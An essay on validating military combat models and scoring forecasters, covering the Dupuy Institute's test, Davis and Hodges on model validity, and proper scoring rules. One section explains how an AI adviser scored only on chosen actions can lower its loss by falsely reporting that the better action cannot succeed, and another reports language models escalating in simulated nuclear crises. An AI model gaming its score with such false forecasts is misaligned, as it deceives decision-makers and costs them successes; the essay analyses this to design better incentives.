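According to a 2022 review cited by Probasco and colleagues, few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, tried to validate its Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model in 1996. The model calculates who wins a battle, how far the attackers advance and how many casualties each side suffers. The test used 76 battalion-level engagements from the First World War onwards.

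The institute ran each battle through the model twice. The second run added a combat effectiveness value, a multiplier for one side's advantages, such as better training. The model predicted the correct result in 68% of battles on the first run and 84% on the second.

A much simpler rule, that the larger side wins, would have been right in 67%. (This is also a stronger relationship than Davis and Blumenthal describe.) The institute's notes on individual battles make it possible to compare the rule with the model's first run in each period:

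| Period | Battles | Larger side won | Model right on first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Second World War | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| Later wars | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 76 | 51 | 52 |

The model did worse than the simple rule in both world wars but considerably better than it in later wars. This is some evidence that the model captures more than numbers, although 30 battles is a small sample. The institute suspects that the model did better on later wars than on the Second World War because of which battles the institute chose.

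The 84% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model calculated effectiveness values from the casualties in the same battle, and no commander can know those before the battle. In one case, German defenders had lost fewer men than predicted, so the model gave them a higher value, which turned a correct prediction of the winner into a wrong one.

In other cases, the advantage went to the side the institute would have expected. The values for four British attacks in the Falklands War were between 1.7 and 2.4. A fairer test would use the values from three of these battles to predict the fourth, and the model might well pass because the values are so close together.

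The model's casualty predictions were too low. On average, it predicted losses of about 6% for attackers and 18% for defenders, while the real averages were 9.5% and 27%. The predicted averages include First World War figures that an analyst had already multiplied by four, because he knew from experience that they would otherwise be too low.

The institute then looked for patterns in the errors. From seven battles involving Japanese forces, it estimated that losses should be multiplied by 2.5 when one side was willing to accept very heavy casualties. The same multiplier also fit later battles involving other armies, such as the Viet Minh. This is better evidence than a fit to the original seven, but the institute had already seen these armies' losses when it decided which of them counted as willing to accept very heavy casualties.

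Even a perfect score on past battles would be weak evidence that a model can predict the results of choices nobody made. At Goose Green in the Falklands, the British attacked and won. In one model the victory might depend on training, and in another on surprise. Both would fit the result, but they would give different predictions about whether the same troops could have won a day later against an enemy who was expecting them. Testing on varied battles helps separate the two explanations, because some well-trained forces attack without surprise. But commanders tend to attack when they expect to win, often for reasons that no database includes, so the history of battles is confounded much as a hospital's records are.

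### Models that are valid only for exploration

*Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Military Simulations* (Davis, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of validity. A model has descriptive validity if it can explain events afterwards, structural validity if it contains the right objects and processes, and predictive validity if it can predict results to a known accuracy. Davis judged that good models of a whole theatre of war have the first two but have predictive validity only in special cases, such as when one side has overwhelming force.

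Davis objected to critics who accused analysts of overestimating losses in the 1991 Gulf War by a factor of ten. Many analysts had presented their figures as upper bounds and warned that losses could be much lower if Iraqi troops were badly led and had poor morale. This defence is fair, but an upper bound ten times too high does little to help a commander choose between two plans.

*Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) later proposed qualified verdicts such as "valid for exploratory analysis". In exploratory analysis, the analyst runs a model under many combinations of assumptions instead of one best guess. Suppose a plan to seize a port works in the model whenever enemy reserves take more than 12 hours to arrive, regardless of weather and road conditions. The staff then knows to find out where those reserves are, or to look for a plan that depends less on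 them.

The share of successful runs depends on which arrival times the analyst tries, so it is not a probability of success. The plan works in 80% of runs if she spreads the times evenly between 0 and 60 hours, but in only 50% if she spreads them between 0 and 24 hours, even though nothing about the enemy has changed.

Exploration also can't show the importance of something the model leaves out. If a model omits the effect of surprise, no number of runs will show that a plan depends on it. Anyone who calls a model "valid for exploratory analysis" should therefore list what it includes and explain why the omissions don't matter for the decision, so that others can dispute the claim.

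### Uses for a bad model

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in some respect, or if no data clearly support or contradict it. By his standard, most combat models are bad. He identifies six legitimate uses for them, each of which needs its own kind of check:

| Use | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
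| Keeping accounts | Software displays where the Air Force's broken and usable parts are | Whether it reads and displays the data correctly |
| Running part of a management system | The same software schedules repairs, using false assumptions about how parts fail | Whether the system works better in practice |
| Arguing from a favourable case | An exotic weapon fails in a simulation that is easier than combat | Whether the simulation really is easier |
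| Prompting ideas | Software suggests ways to move supplies in wartime | How many good ideas it produces for its cost |
| Selling an idea | An architect shows clients a scale model | Whether it represents the idea and its benefits are real |
| Training a particular behaviour | A train simulator shows unrealistic stripes through the side windows because realistic poles would flicker and distract trainees | Whether trainees learn the behaviour |

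Arguing from a favourable case is especially useful for decisions that happen once. If a plan fails in a simulation where every radio works and the enemy never adapts, a commander has good reason to drop it, though success in that simulation would not be a reason to adopt it. The argument holds only if reality is harder than the simulation in every respect that matters, which isn't always true. For example, a plan that would have worked against the Iraqi army of 1991 could fail in a simulation that assumes determined opponents.

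Software that generates courses of action can be used to prompt ideas. The staff can judge a suggested plan on its merits, wherever it came from. If the software also gives the plan a 70% chance of success, that number needs separate evidence. Hodges warns that "a bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". He imagines replacing a combat model with his fifteen-year-old nephew, who would fill in the numbers on briefing charts at a much lower cost. Researchers would then keep only the charts they could explain, and any idea those charts prompted would have the same standing as one from the model.

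### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

A stronger objection is that no such model can be validated. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue this in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* about models of groundwater and rock, some of which governments use to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites. Groundwater and rock are open systems, which means modellers know some inputs only partly and can't exclude outside influences. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out. A match with observations therefore doesn't prove the model is correct.

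Oreskes and colleagues argue that a model can match observations without being correct. They compare this to a man who promises to stay at home and work if it rains. If we find him at home working, we can't conclude that it is raining. Observations can only partially confirm a model. Modellers also often adjust a model until it fits, so the fit may result more from repeated adjustment than from how well the model represents the ground. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked earlier predictions. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed.

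The argument refutes claims that a test has proved a model true, but validation for an intended use doesn't require such proof. An army may need to know whether a convoy will arrive by dawn, and an error of an hour may not matter. It can compare the model's predictions with the arrival times of a hundred earlier convoys without a correct theory of traffic.

Oreskes and colleagues anticipate this reply. If a model only has to be adequate for showing that a waste site meets a regulation, they ask, who has established that the regulation is adequate? They also worry that modellers will relax the standard until the model can pass. These risks are real, but they are reasons to set the tolerance before the test and to let people who would suffer from a mistake challenge it, not to conclude that no tolerance could be right.

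Changed conditions remain a problem even when the purpose is stated. For example, a hundred convoys on quiet roads are poor evidence about a convoy under air attack. Most battle plans have some parts that a tester can check against many similar cases, such as driving times and fuel use, and others that may have no similar case, such as how a particular enemy commander will respond. A tester who validates the driving times should report that the enemy's response is still a guess.

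### How a false forecast can escape checking

Instead of validating the model behind each piece of advice, a decision-maker can score the adviser's forecasts over many different decisions. A common score is squared error. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an adviser who forecasts a probability q has a loss of (q − outcome)². When the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

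The adviser can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the adviser gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The incentive fails when the forecasts determine which action people take. Suppose the adviser knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.05. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast and scores only that forecast.

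| Adviser's report | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.05 | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| False | 0 | 0.05 | B | About 0.05 | 5% |

The adviser cuts its expected loss by about 80% by reporting that A can't succeed. Nobody finds out that the report was false, because nobody tries A. Over 100 such decisions, B would succeed about five times, as forecast. The adviser would therefore have an excellent record, even though the decision-maker would have about 55 fewer successes than if they had chosen A each time.

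This can happen without any intention to deceive. A developer who trains AI advisers on this score, or keeps the ones that score best, will favour those that steer people towards predictable failure.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the general problem, using a set-up from Chen and Kash. An expert reports the probability of every outcome under every action. A decision rule, fixed in advance, turns the report into a probability for each action. The decision-maker then takes one action and sees only its outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule does not lead to truthful reports.

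### The price of honest forecasts

One solution is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide the loss by that chance, as importance sampling does with past records. Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. Dividing by these probabilities cancels them out of the expected loss, so both forecasts count fully. An honest adviser expects a loss of 0.24 for A plus 0.0475 for the other action, or about 0.29. One that reports A as 0 expects 0.60 + 0.0475, or about 0.65. Without the division, lying would still give a lower expected loss than honesty, about 0.05 compared with 0.24.

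If an action has no chance of being taken, no scoring rule can make honesty about it strictly better than lying. Suppose the decision-maker will choose A whether the adviser reports 5% or 10% for B. The adviser's payment can then depend only on the report and on what happens after A. If two advisers agree about A, but one believes 5% for B and the other believes 10%, they will both expect the same payment for a given report. No scoring rule can therefore make honesty strictly better for both of them.

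In the example, taking the worse action 1% of the time lowers the success rate from 60% to 59.45%, or about one extra failure in every 180 decisions. A website could easily accept this, but a general would have to be willing to order an attack that he expected to fail. If advisers know that he would ignore the lottery, the incentive disappears. Cutting the chance to one in 10,000 lowers the success rate by less, but the rare penalty then has to be multiplied by 10,000, and an adviser may never make enough forecasts to face it.

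A less demanding solution is to reward success. If the decision-maker subtracts 1 from the loss whenever the chosen action succeeds, the expected loss for an honest forecast becomes p(1 − p) − p, or −p². This is −0.36 for A and −0.0025 for B, so the adviser does best by getting A chosen and reporting 0.6 for it. The adviser could still report anything below 0.6 for B, so the decision-maker gets good advice on which action to choose and an honest forecast for A, but learns nothing reliable about B.

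Both solutions assume that the adviser cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on decision markets, in which people forecast what will happen if an organisation adopts a policy, assumed that the forecasters had no stake in the decision. The paper considers experts who do. For example, a contractor whose weapons would be used in an attack may gain far more from the attack than he loses on a bad forecast.

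The reasons for a decision may confound even an honest forecast of its outcome. Suppose a general orders an attack only when his scouts find the enemy weak, which is half the time. Attacks succeed 80% of the time against a weak enemy and 20% against a strong one. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of success if the general orders an attack will be right. But if a minister orders the attack without waiting for the scouts, the chance of success is 50%. Choosing by lottery would also remove this confounding.

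### Language models in simulated crises

Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that, in research on simulated nuclear crises, leading language models have shown a pronounced bias towards escalation when time is short. These results show which actions the models choose, but not whether a different choice would have prevented a war, because a simulated crisis has no real outcome. Having experienced officers play the same game would show whether the models choose as people do, but officers may behave differently in a real crisis.

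The finding is still a useful warning, because a staff can look for the same tendency in the plans a model recommends. Checking the model's predictions about those plans would be harder. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an officer who receives several options for a strike, each with an estimate of civilian harm. Afterwards, investigators can compare only one option's estimate with what happened. If the officer always picks the option with the lowest estimate, the harm will tend to be worse than predicted, for the same reason that a planner tends to pick actions its world model overrates.

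Past decisions can only partly test a language model's conditional forecasts, because nobody observes the outcome of an option that wasn't chosen. If a tester asks the model for the chance of success under two options in each of 200 decisions, at most 200 of the 400 forecasts can be scored. A model that knows which policies governments usually choose, and how those usually turn out, could do well without being able to compare the options.

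The tester could instead use public programmes for which governments chose the locations by lottery, such as a job scheme introduced in only some towns. She would ask the model to predict average results with and without the scheme, then compare both predictions with the results in real towns. The programmes would have to be recent enough that their results weren't in the model's training data. This would test whether the model can predict the effects of actions, but someone would still have to argue that skill at predicting the effects of job schemes carries over to battles.
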